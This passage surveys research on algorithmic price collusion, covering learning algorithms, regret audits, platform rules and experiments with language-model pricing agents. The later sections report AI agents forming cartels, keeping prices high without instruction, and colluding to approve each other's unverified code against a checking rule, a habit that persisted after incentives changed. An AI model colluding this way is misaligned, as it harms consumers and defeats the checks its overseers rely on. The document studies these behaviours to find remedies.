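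Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) tested such counterfactual updating in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, with 100 possible prices. Their two sellers had a unit cost of 2, and customers would pay up to 10. When the sellers ignored future profit and updated their profit estimates for every price, they quickly reached the Nash price, just above 2. When they updated only the estimate for the price they had charged, their prices stayed well above cost. With five sellers, updating only that estimate rarely led to high prices.

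Full counterfactual updating requires a firm to know its rivals' prices and how customers choose between sellers. Asker and colleagues also tried a version that requires a firm to know only that demand falls as prices rise. For example, a firm that sold nothing at 7 would also have sold nothing at 8, so it can lower its estimate for 8 without trying that price. This version brought prices down far more than random experiments did.

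A penalty would correct these errors only indirectly. To calculate it, a designer would have to compare a seller's estimate for a high price with what that price would earn against the rival's current price. A designer who knew what the price would earn could use that number directly in the update.

Asker and colleagues found that when sellers remembered past prices and valued future profit, counterfactual updating led to lower prices than ordinary updating, though prices could still exceed the Nash level. Some of the excess came from threats, as in Friedman's strategy. But comparisons with sellers that had no memory showed that much of it was unrelated to punishment, so a penalty on retaliation would not remove that part either.

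### Experiments that move together

Some pricing software ignores rivals and treats the firm as a monopolist. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) simulated two such sellers, each using the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. For each possible price, UCB adds a bonus to the average profit from that price so far. The bonus is larger the less often the seller has tried the price. The seller then charges the price with the highest total.

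Each seller's demand was 0.48 − 0.9 × (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price), plus random noise in its profit. The Nash price was 0.40 and the monopoly price 0.80. After two million rounds, sellers with very noisy profits charged about 0.40, while sellers with little noise charged about 0.80. Low noise led to high prices because two identical algorithms that receive nearly identical profits try the same prices at the same time. The two sellers' final prices were within one cent of each other in 69 percent of the low-noise simulations and 3 percent of the high-noise ones.

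Matching experiments mislead a seller about its customers. If it fits a straight line to its own prices and sales, the estimated slope is

estimated slope = −0.9 + 0.6 × r

where r is how much the rival's price tends to rise when the seller's own price rises by 1. If the rival's price moves independently, r is 0 and the estimate is correct. If the two always move together, r is 1 and the slope appears to be −0.3, so customers seem only a third as sensitive to price as they are. The seller then believes that demand is 0.48 − 0.3 × (own price), for which the best price is 0.80, exactly the monopoly price. UCB doesn't fit a line, but matching experiments distort its average profits in the same way.

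Two further tests support this explanation. When the sellers charged a random price in 1 percent of rounds and the price with the best record in the rest, they reached the Nash price at every noise level. When one seller copied the other's price in real time, both reached the monopoly price at every noise level.

One percent random pricing was enough in Hansen and colleagues' test, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza's players needed 67 percent. This may be partly because Hansen and colleagues' sellers averaged profits over their whole history, while Q-learning gives more weight to recent rounds. Not every kind of randomness helps. *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that a little randomness in how UCB breaks ties may not prevent persistent high prices, even between agents that do not know they have a rival.

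To detect this mechanism, a penalty would have to depend on how closely a seller's price changes follow its rival's, so it would also penalise firms whose costs rise together. A designer can instead address the cause by making each seller's experiments independent, which doesn't require seeing the rival's prices.

### A demand curve without the rival

Two 2026 papers study sellers who fit the mistaken straight line and charge the price it implies. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026), sellers first set independent random prices for a period, which could represent prices that staff set before the firm bought its software. They then stop experimenting and update their demand curves every round.

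The theorem guarantees that prices end above the Nash level if the sellers' average starting prices are similar and all on the same side of that level. For two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of starting averages meet this condition. The theorem does not guarantee high prices when the condition is not met.

Sellers that start with low prices can end up charging the highest ones. Suppose both sellers begin with the same average price, below the Nash level. Their early experiments are independent, so each seller's first estimate of how its price affects its sales is about right, and both raise their prices. Because the prices now rise together, sales fall less than they would if only one seller raised its price, and each seller comes to underestimate the effect of its own price. With very small initial experiments and enough time, both reach the monopoly price. If they start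 between the Nash and monopoly prices, they stay at their starting price.

Baek and colleagues also simulated apartment rentals in Greater Boston, using apartments that differed from one another and a more realistic demand curve. Rents again rose above the competitive benchmark, and they rose most when landlords' starting rents were similar and either all above or all below it. The simulation uses actual Boston rents as that benchmark, so it cannot show whether those rents were already too high.

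In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026), sellers keep experimenting while they use their estimates. If all sellers keep making random price changes of constant size, prices converge to the Nash level, although the experiments permanently cost them some profit. If the changes shrink over time, prices can settle at many levels, depending partly on chance. In simulations where two sellers shrank their changes at the same rate, most runs ended above the Nash price. When one seller shrank them much faster than the other, prices clustered around the Nash price.

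Wu and Zeevi therefore call the high prices brittle. A seller that experiments much more than its rival changes its price mostly on its own, so its estimate of the slope becomes accurate and it can respond better to its rival. Each seller has a reason to experiment more than the other, until both experiment constantly and prices become competitive.

The simplest correction is to include the rival's price in the demand model. In Wu and Zeevi's model, the market reaches the Nash price even if only one seller does this, provided the others keep experimenting. A penalty could instead be based on the error in the estimated slope, but calculating that error requires the same correct demand model.

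### Whether better learning is the remedy

Calvano and colleagues would call the high prices that come from these learning errors spurious collusion. On this view, the prices result from a "failure to optimize", which firms that want more profit will correct. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* concludes that the risk of algorithmic collusion is often overstated. In its simulations, most of the widely used algorithms of this kind reached the Nash price. High prices appeared only when all sellers used the same version of certain algorithms, such as UCB, and disappeared as the number of sellers grew.

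Theory also supports this for mean-based algorithms, which are common and mostly choose whichever prices would have done best against the rival's past prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that two no-regret sellers of this type reach competitive prices in their basic model. The highest price always does worse than some lower one, so both sellers abandon it, and the same then happens to the next highest. The proof gives little information about how quickly this happens, because its upper bound on the time needed includes a factor of k^(3k), where k is the number of possible prices. For 20 prices, that factor is about 10^78.

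Wu and Zeevi add that firms have an incentive to account for rivals' prices, because in their model sellers that do so always earn more than those that do not. But this result assumes that sellers that ignore rivals' prices keep paying for constant experiments. If two such sellers phased out their experiments together, they might prefer to keep ignoring each other's prices.

In one of Wu and Zeevi's simulated markets, for example, the Nash price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08. Two sellers charging the monopoly price each earn 2.60 per round. If one learns the true demand curve, it can charge 1.67 and earn 2.78 until its rival adapts. If prices then fall to the Nash level, it earns 2.44. A patient firm could therefore lose by learning the true curve, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms may jointly benefit from being "willfully misspecified".

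The seller with fixed random odds is a stronger counterexample because those odds are already its most profitable strategy, and a better optimiser would be more likely to find them. The seller still has regret, because regret is calculated with the learner's past prices held fixed. With the learner charging 0.98, the seller would have earned 0.97 per round by always charging 0.97, but it actually earns 0.37. However, if it had really charged 0.97 throughout, the learner would have undercut it, forcing it to keep lowering its price.

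Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition to include strategies without explicit threats. Hartline told Quanta Magazine that the case is not algorithmic collusion, and proposed banning every pricing algorithm that can have calibrated regret. This would ban the second seller's strategy but allow the learner's. Aaron Roth, one of the paper's authors, told the magazine that he does not know what regulators should do. He said that a seller can have regret simply because it prices badly, which has not historically been illegal.

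A designer could calculate the second seller's regret from both sellers' prices and the demand curve, then subtract it from that seller's reward. Auditors can use a similar measure from outside. A large enough penalty would make the fixed odds unattractive, and prices would fall if the seller switched to an algorithm with no calibrated regret. But the penalty would also punish a seller that merely prices badly, and no firm would choose it, since in this market it could reduce profit from 0.37 per round to almost nothing.

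## Audits and market rules applied from outside

Hartline's proposal to ban calibrated regret requires a way to detect it. He and his co-authors have designed an audit that uses one seller's records and doesn't need the seller's source code or its rivals' cooperation. Other researchers change the market rather than the algorithms, for instance by making a shopping site show buyers only the cheaper seller.

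### Regret measured price by price

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, start from the principle that a seller is not colluding if it responds to its market about as profitably as it can. They measure how far a seller falls short of this by its calibrated regret:

R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

Here pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, and uₜ(p) is the profit the seller would have earned in that round by charging p, given what rivals actually charged. The replacement rule σ maps each price to another, for example 1.925 to 1.66.

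Suppose a seller in the simulated duopoly can charge only three prices and has this record over 100 rounds:

| Price charged | Rounds | Rival's price | Profit per round | Best replacement | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 60 | 1.925 | 0.338 | 1.66, earning 0.412 | 0.074 |
| 1.66 | 20 | 1.925 | 0.412 | None | 0 |
| 1.473 | 20 | 1.473 | 0.223 | None | 0 |

The seller's calibrated regret is 0.60 × 0.074, or about 0.045 per round. The seller may have charged 1.925 to avoid a price war, but this does not lower its regret because the formula holds the rival's prices fixed. A learning error would not lower it either. The auditor therefore does not have to distinguish genuine collusion, which is sustained by threats, from spurious collusion, which results from learning errors.

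The measure also does not penalize one seller for another's conduct. A seller that charges 1.66 against a rival at 1.925 has no regret, regardless of the average price, while the rival has a regret of about 0.10.

Sellers can also use what they know about demand without failing the audit. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, because the audit tests each price only against the rounds in which the hotel used it.

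### What the audit computes

For each round, the seller records the probability its algorithm gave to each price, the price it charged, and how much it sold. The auditor estimates sales at other prices from the rounds in which the algorithm happened to choose them. Suppose the algorithm charges 1.66 in a random tenth of rounds, and the seller sells 0.60 units each time. The auditor enters 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 for those rounds and 0 for the rest, so the average over all rounds is 0.60, the correct figure.

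The auditor then finds the best replacement for each price and adds up the gains. Because it does not know the seller's unit cost, it repeats the calculation for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest result. It then adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the regret the regulator tolerates.

With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r will very probably pass. One whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will very probably fail. Between those levels, either result is possible. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

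T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest of them, α is the accepted chance of error, and π is the lowest probability with which the seller ever charges any price.

In Calvano and colleagues' duopoly, two sellers at the typical price of 1.78 each have a regret of about 0.032. The regulator must set r at 0.016 or lower to fail them reliably. With a 5 percent chance of error, the formula gives about 630 billion rounds if there are 15 prices, each charged at least 1 percent of the time, and about 190 million if there are only three, each charged at least 10 percent of the time.

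These data requirements are only partly due to a cautious proof, because the test's error margin shrinks at the same slow rate. Even a perfectly competitive seller needs at least a quarter of that data to pass. Hartline and colleagues leave a more efficient test to future work, and in a later paper they recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

Honest sellers also lose profit by charging random prices. To charge each of the 15 prices at least 1 percent of the time, a seller that otherwise charges the Nash price must price at random in 15 percent of rounds. This reduces its profit by about 3 percent if its rival stays at the Nash price.

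*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that a seller try every price. For a price the seller never charges, the auditor assumes that it would have sold as much as at the next lower price it did use. A shop that always charges 2.99 and never 3.00 can therefore pass. But a seller that charges 1.473 in every round would fail, because the auditor assumes that it could have sold as much at 1.97. The seller still has to experiment enough to show that its prices are competitive.

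Both versions judge what a seller's algorithm did during the audited period. A seller that tossed a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm would pass if it happened to run the competitive one. Harrington's proposed prohibition, by contrast, would apply to the algorithm itself.

### High prices that pass

The audit's tolerance for regret, r, can allow a large overcharge. If both sellers in the duopoly charge 1.69, each could gain only about 0.016 per round by undercutting, so both would pass with r set at 0.016. Yet their price index is 0.48 and their profit gain is about 0.69. Regret grows roughly with the square of the overcharge, so small overcharges produce very little regret. A lower r would catch more of them, but halving r quadruples the data required.

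Uncertainty about costs leaves a bigger gap in the audit. The typical price of 1.78 would be the Nash price if both sellers' unit cost were about 1.35 instead of 1, so an auditor who considers that cost plausible would pass the price. If the auditor considers a cost of 1.53 plausible, even the monopoly price would pass.

The 2025 paper shows that ordinary learning can lead to this result without deception. Two Q-learning sellers with no memory had costs of 0.10 and 0.20. After a million rounds, they usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. A cut-off of 0.006 would catch the seller only if the auditor could rule out the higher cost.

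Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry and requiring third-party software to log the costs its users enter. The audit also assumes that a seller's cost stays constant. A petrol station's wholesale cost changes from day to day, so its auditor would need a record of those changes.

The audit would be easier to evade if it used a weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, which compares a seller's earnings with those from the best single price. In an example from the 2024 paper, one seller always charges 0.66. The other can recognize customers who place a low value on both products, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. This second seller earns about 0.178 per customer, slightly more than any single price would earn, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it would earn about 0.013 more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, and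 calibrated regret includes this gain.

The 2025 paper proves that the problem remains even when sellers lack such private information. One seller can manipulate another that uses a common type of learning algorithm, so that both charge high prices in a substantial share of rounds. Both earn more than they would under competition, and neither has best-in-hindsight regret.

A test for calibrated regret rules out tacit collusion only if every seller passes. A learner facing a price leader can pass while prices stay high, because only the leader has regret. When all sellers have vanishing calibrated regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, of which Nash equilibrium is a special case. In a correlated equilibrium, no seller can gain by replacing any of its prices with another, given what its rivals charge when it uses that price.

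The 2026 survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes the audit as a test of competitive behaviour because, it accepts, a deliberate price leader looks the same as an ignorant seller who charges too much. Hartline and colleagues consider it acceptable to fail the ignorant seller because good algorithms are readily available. That argument is weaker for a small shop that would have to replace its software to pass.

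### Why learners cannot avoid sharing information

Regulators could try to stop algorithms from exchanging information. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that a complete ban would rule out a broad range of good learning algorithms.

Their proof builds on an example with three actions. In the first half of the rounds, action 1 earns 0.50 per round and action 2 loses 1. In the second half, action 1 loses 1 and action 2 earns 1. Action 3 always earns nothing. No single action earns more than zero overall, but a learner with no calibrated regret must switch from action 1 to action 2 soon enough to earn at least 0.25 per round. The learner's choices then carry useful information about its environment. The full proof replaces the changing environment with a second learner that adjusts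 gradually.

The paper applies this result to recent American laws and bills, including laws in California and New York, but those two laws do not apply to independent learners. The theorem is also a worst-case result about specially constructed games. It is a good argument against banning every useful correlation between algorithms, but it does not show that competitors need to pool private data. The paper recommends closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and legal protection for algorithms that pass a data audit.

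### Regret as a training penalty

A designer who used calibrated regret as the penalty would avoid the audit's main blind spot, because the designer knows the firm's own cost. The designer would not need to know the Nash price or the rival's cost. Unlike CURB's penalty on reactions, this penalty would also apply to high prices without retaliation. It would depend on the price the agent charges, so it would change which price has the highest entry in a Q-table.

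In the duopoly, a weight λ above about 1.5 would make the monopoly price less rewarding than the Nash price for both sellers. Small overcharges would be harder to remove. Even with λ = 10, if both sellers charged 1.53, each would get a reward of about 0.236, compared with 0.223 at the Nash price, so a threat of retaliation could still sustain the higher price.

The designer would also have to estimate the profits the agent would have earned at other prices, and average them over many rounds, because a penalty based on the best reply in each round would punish the agent for failing to predict a random change in its rival's price.

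A firm could avoid these difficulties by choosing an algorithm that already guarantees vanishing calibrated regret. For existing software, the economists Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner have proposed a "pricing wrapper" that monitors the algorithm and ensures that the two together satisfy a no-regret condition. Neither approach controls a rival's software, so a price leader could still keep prices high.

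### Showing buyers the cheaper seller

An online marketplace can influence every seller at once because it decides which offers buyers see. *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that reward price cuts with more exposure. Under the simplest rule, the marketplace shows only the cheapest seller and breaks ties at random.

In the duopoly, this rule makes undercutting much more tempting. If both sellers charge 1.80, each is equally likely to appear and earns about 0.28 per round on average. A seller that charges slightly less gets every sale and earns about 0.55. But sellers patient enough to have a discount factor above 0.5 could still sustain 1.80 by threatening to price at cost after any undercut.

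Johnson and colleagues found that display rules could help consumers in theory even when sellers were infinitely patient and wanted to collude. In simulations with Q-learning sellers, however, those gains sometimes required rules that also considered past prices and treated sellers unequally. Such rules stopped the algorithms from taking turns to serve customers and splitting the profits. They may be hard to adopt where a platform must treat sellers equally, as Amazon's UK store must when it chooses which offer to feature.

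Showing one seller also leaves buyers with less choice. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, trained a platform to find a less restrictive rule. The platform set a price ceiling and displayed every seller at or below it. In each training episode, two Q-learning sellers adapted to the rule for 50,000 rounds. The platform then received a reward equal to consumer surplus, the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay.

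The learned rules raised consumer surplus to about 0.94, the maximum possible in that market, and outperformed both of Johnson and colleagues' rules. The sellers almost always charged about 1.24, the lowest profitable price on the grid. The learned rules worked more like price regulation than a remedy for collusion, because this price is well below the Nash price of 1.473 and cuts each seller's profit to about half of what it would earn by competing normally.

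A fixed ceiling also failed when costs changed. With unit costs of 1.38 or 1.67, sellers could not make a profit under it, and consumer surplus fell to zero. A ceiling that depended on current prices adapted better if the platform had also encountered random prices in training, but it still did worse at the new costs than Johnson and colleagues' rule based on past prices.

### Ceilings when the platform cannot see costs

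Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues (2022), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, took up this weakness in an October 2026 revision. Both sellers' unit cost was either 1 or 1.50, and the platform saw only their prices. The researchers compared learned rules with two simple ones: a fixed ceiling of 1.55, and a ceiling equal to the lower of the two prices but never below 1.31 or above 1.55. The last row below, calculated from the demand formula, shows consumer surplus if both sellers appeared and charged the Nash price:

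| Display rule | Surplus at cost 1 | Surplus at cost 1.50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Ceiling that follows the lower price | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned rules, median | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |
| Ordinary competition | 0.715 | 0.346 | 0.530 |

The learned rules beat the fixed ceiling by 8.4 percent on average but did worse in five of the 25 runs. The simple rule that followed the lower price had a higher average than the learned rules and is much easier to explain to sellers.

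Under one of the best learned rules, sellers settled at prices of 1.31 when their cost was 1 and 1.55 when it was 1.50. In the low-cost case, a seller that raised its price would no longer be shown to buyers, while one that cut its price to 1.24 would earn 0.133 instead of 0.152. In the high-cost case, each seller earned only about 0.02 per round, compared with 0.15 at the Nash price. With profits that low, real sellers with rent or wages to pay might leave the platform. The researchers considered only consumer surplus and did not establish whether the rules would work against other learning algorithms.

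### Counterparts on a trading venue

Regret is easier to calculate in an auction. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), an analyst who has all the bids and knows the rules can work out exactly what any other bid would have won and cost, so bidders do not need to experiment at random. Chassang and colleagues have applied a related test to real bids in procurement auctions.

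An exchange that records every order could try the same calculation. In the two-speculator example from Dou and colleagues' market, a trader that orders 125 units when 188 would earn the most has a regret of 7.8. The calculation would detect both price triggers and over-pruning, the shared learning error that makes traders place small orders. But continuous trading is harder to replay than an auction, because other traders and market makers may respond to a changed order.

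A trader's private estimate of an asset's value poses a problem similar to that of the unknown cost. If an asset is worth 2 but a trader believes it is worth 1.75, the trader's best choice is an order of 125. The value of an option that expires the same day is soon known, but the auditor of a share trader would have to decide which estimates were reasonable.

The trading rule closest to a display rule is one that sends orders to whoever quotes the best price. A venue that rewarded the first dealer to improve a quote would give dealers the incentive that Nasdaq dealers lacked in the early 1990s.

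A smaller tick size, the minimum step between prices, would make it cheaper to offer a slightly better quote. This may not be enough to prevent collusion, since sellers in pricing simulations by Calvano and colleagues and by Klein still earned more than under competition when the price steps were finer.

A venue could also publish less information. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* supports limits on market transparency and on the data algorithms may use, because collusion in its simulations depended strongly on what the algorithms could observe. Hiding the last price ended the traders' extra profit in Dou and colleagues' low-noise market. In practice, it would also deprive honest investors of information, and it would not correct over-pruning.

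### Who acts and who pays

| Measure | Who must act | What they must observe | Cost to honest firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated-regret audit | A regulator, with every seller taking part | Each seller's prices, price probabilities and sales, and a range of plausible costs | Record-keeping and random prices |
| Regret penalty in training | Each firm | Its own cost and its likely sales at other prices | Lower profit, especially if rivals do not adopt it |
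| Display rule | The platform | Current prices, and sometimes past ones | Lost sales or very thin margins |
| Regret audit of traders | The exchange or a regulator | All orders and the asset's value | Having to justify private valuations |
| Less price information | The exchange | Nothing about individual traders | Less accurate trading decisions |

Display rules need the least information about sellers, but they rely on the platform wanting lower prices. Johnson and colleagues found that a platform can benefit from promoting competition, but its other tools may reduce competition. Hickok (2024) simulated a platform that used its private knowledge of demand to recommend prices to sellers with pricing algorithms, and average consumer surplus fell by 31 percent.

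## Language models that set prices

A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to follow instructions and write replies, can set prices in a market without being trained there. The firm writes a prompt that describes the task, adds the latest prices, sales and profits each round, and receives a price in return. The model's developer has already trained it, partly on how well people liked its answers, and the firm usually cannot change that training. The firm therefore has no pricing reward from which to subtract a penalty, and can change only its instructions and the figures it gives the model.

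### The effect of a few words

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) were the first to show that sellers controlled by language models can reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. They ran Calvano and colleagues' duopoly with OpenAI's GPT-4 controlling each seller. The sellers knew their unit cost but not the demand curve. Each round, they saw up to 100 rounds of history and the notes they had written the round before.

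Each run lasted 300 rounds. That is less than two weeks at one round per hour, so the objection that learning takes years does not apply here.

The researchers compared two prompts, both telling the model to maximise long-run profit. The first added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Across 21 runs of each, both prompts led to prices above the Nash level. The first led to much higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to the monopoly level.

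The second prompt gave the model no new information, because sellers with the first prompt also said, when asked, that lower prices increase sales. A regulator who searched the two prompts for instructions to collude would find none. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

The sellers may have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers reset runs to an early round and replaced one seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. When that seller chose its price again, it charged substantially more.

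In practice, sellers retaliated only mildly. According to estimates reproduced in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, a seller with the first prompt followed a rival's 10-cent cut with a cut of about 1 cent in the next round. The best one-round reply in this market would be a cut of about 4 cents. A Q-learning seller can learn to expect retaliation only from its rival's behavior, but a language model may already expect it because of its training text. If so, a penalty that stopped sellers from retaliating could leave prices high.

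*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with three to eight agents, each maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they formed an ordinary cartel, agreeing on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they used public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it gives no competitive price for comparison, and sellers with identical costs can also arrive at the same price by competing. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Claude also formed a cartel in a vending-machine business.

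### Telling the model not to collude

The simplest substitute for a reward penalty is to tell the model in its prompt not to collude, but experiments on whether this works have had conflicting results. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested GPT-5-mini in a similar duopoly. Two sellers with a long-term goal charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. When the prompt also told them to avoid collusion, they charged 1.04, barely above their unit cost of 1. At that price, each seller earns about a tenth of what it would earn at the Nash price, so few firms would keep the instruction.

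In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found no reliable improvement from a written ban on collusion. Their sellers chose quantities instead of prices, with 90 runs per condition. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs. It fell to 5.6 percent of runs when a separate system monitored the market and imposed sanctions.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion* falls between these results. It used DeepSeek-V3.1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with Fish and colleagues' two prompts, and compared a warning that the market was monitored with a penalty and a new competitor. The figures are price indices, averaged over seven runs:

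| Treatment | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Penalty subtracted from profit | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller that prices at random | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The penalty, which is the closest equivalent to a reward penalty, reduces the profit figure shown to the model by an amount that grows with the seller's accumulated overcharge and the average market price. The sellers did not have the formula, and their notes contained no clear sign that they had detected a penalty. By the last 50 rounds, the penalty was reducing that figure by only about 5 percent under the first prompt.

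However, calculating the penalty requires knowing the Nash and monopoly prices, as with a price cap. The penalty also leaves the model unchanged, so nothing in the experiment suggests that prices would stay low after the penalty stopped.

An instruction can weaken collusion even if it doesn't mention collusion. In another experiment by Keppo and colleagues, two sellers using an open DeepSeek model charged 22 percent more than the Nash price when both were told to value future profit. When one was told to maximise only its current profit, the figure fell to 10 percent. One firm can make that change alone, but it has little reason to. Keppo and colleagues also doubt that authorities could currently monitor what firms write in their prompts.

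### Four sellers, four developers

Real competitors may buy their models from different developers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this case in a market with four sellers, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum. All the models received a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first prompt. In this market, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

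Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds. Where two models shared a market, each controlled two sellers. The results come from the last 50 rounds, and a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of them:

| Models in the market | Profit gain | Price index | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 0.80 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 1.33 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 |
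| GPT | −0.15 | 1.78 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 1.03 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.68 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.32 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.30 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.30 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.11 | 5 |

In 14 of the GPT sellers' 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. The sellers' low profits therefore do not show that they were competing. An authority that looked only at profits would miss the high prices.

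Four of the Gemini runs stayed at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini seller opened. Each seller in these runs earned about 0.034 per round, less than half of its Nash profit, yet the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes. The demand formula implies that a seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54, sixteen times as much. A threat of retaliation isn't needed to explain why the sellers kept a price that harmed all of them, and a better pricing algorithm would have abandoned it.

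Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were combined mattered more. Gemini set the highest opening prices and stopped cutting them while they were still high, so its markets tended to settle at high prices. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling. None of the effects in two-model markets remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single result.

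The sellers that kept prices high did not profit most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini's sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with all four, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

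A penalty for price leadership would therefore fall mainly on Gemini's owner, which gained less from the high price than its rivals did, while a penalty on profits would mainly affect DeepSeek's owner, whose seller charged less.

A penalty on retaliation would rarely apply to the sellers Lee tested. After round 30, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the round after a new undercut only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 percent. But these figures include undercuts of a single cent, and Lee did not force any seller to make a large cut, which might have drawn a stronger response.

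Lee expects the ranking of models to go out of date quickly. More capable models, or the same models with more time to reason, might identify 3.00 as a bad price and might also be better at sustaining a profitable one.

### A habit that outlasted its reward

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies what happens when incentives change after agents have begun to collude. The main experiment uses code checking rather than pricing. Two agents each check a piece of code and then judge each other's work. A rule lets an agent accept its partner's work only on the basis of a complete log, but the log is too long to fit in the messages they can exchange, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

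Agents earn 10 points for each correct verdict, however, and accepting usually pays more. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept. Once a pair had done this twice, the experiment saved its history and continued it under different conditions, with 15 pairs for each model. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
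|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect on any of the models, but it was barely large enough to matter. Accepting correct work earned 10 points and drew a 10-point penalty, for a total of zero, the same as rejecting it, so an agent confident in its partner's work had nothing to gain by switching. The test also lasted at most four episodes, whereas the penalty on DeepSeek's prices in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion* applied throughout 300 rounds and grew with the overcharge.

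Cahyono fixed the cause by letting complete logs through, and this worked immediately. With faults planted in one agent's work, the other agent accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

These results apply only partly to pricing. Neither agent in the code task could profit by betraying the other, whereas a seller at a high price can gain by undercutting. The repair also has no clear equivalent in pricing. The problem in the code task came from a rule that nobody could follow, but high prices can be profitable even in a market that works as designed. The lesson about memory carries over best. A firm that changes a pricing agent's instructions or incentives may also need to delete the agent's old notes and price history, or the agent may continue as before.

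### Whether the tendency travels with the agent

Q-learning sellers lost most of their coordination when they met new partners. In the code task, however, agents still accepted unverified work after the reward ended and a new agent replaced their partner. They did so in 73 percent of their verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini, while the new agents never did.

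When the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. Cahyono's explanation is that the belief that a summary is good enough does not depend on the partner.

A small pilot with GPT-6-Luna in Fish and colleagues' duopoly gave a different result. In three of five markets, both sellers' prices settled into a range around the monopoly price. They stayed there in all 30 later rounds when neither seller was replaced, but in only 9 of 30 when one was. New sellers opened above the monopoly price, near the price ceiling in their prompt, so replacing a seller did not bring competition. Cahyono concluded that the pilot could not test persistence properly because the new sellers did not start from competitive prices.

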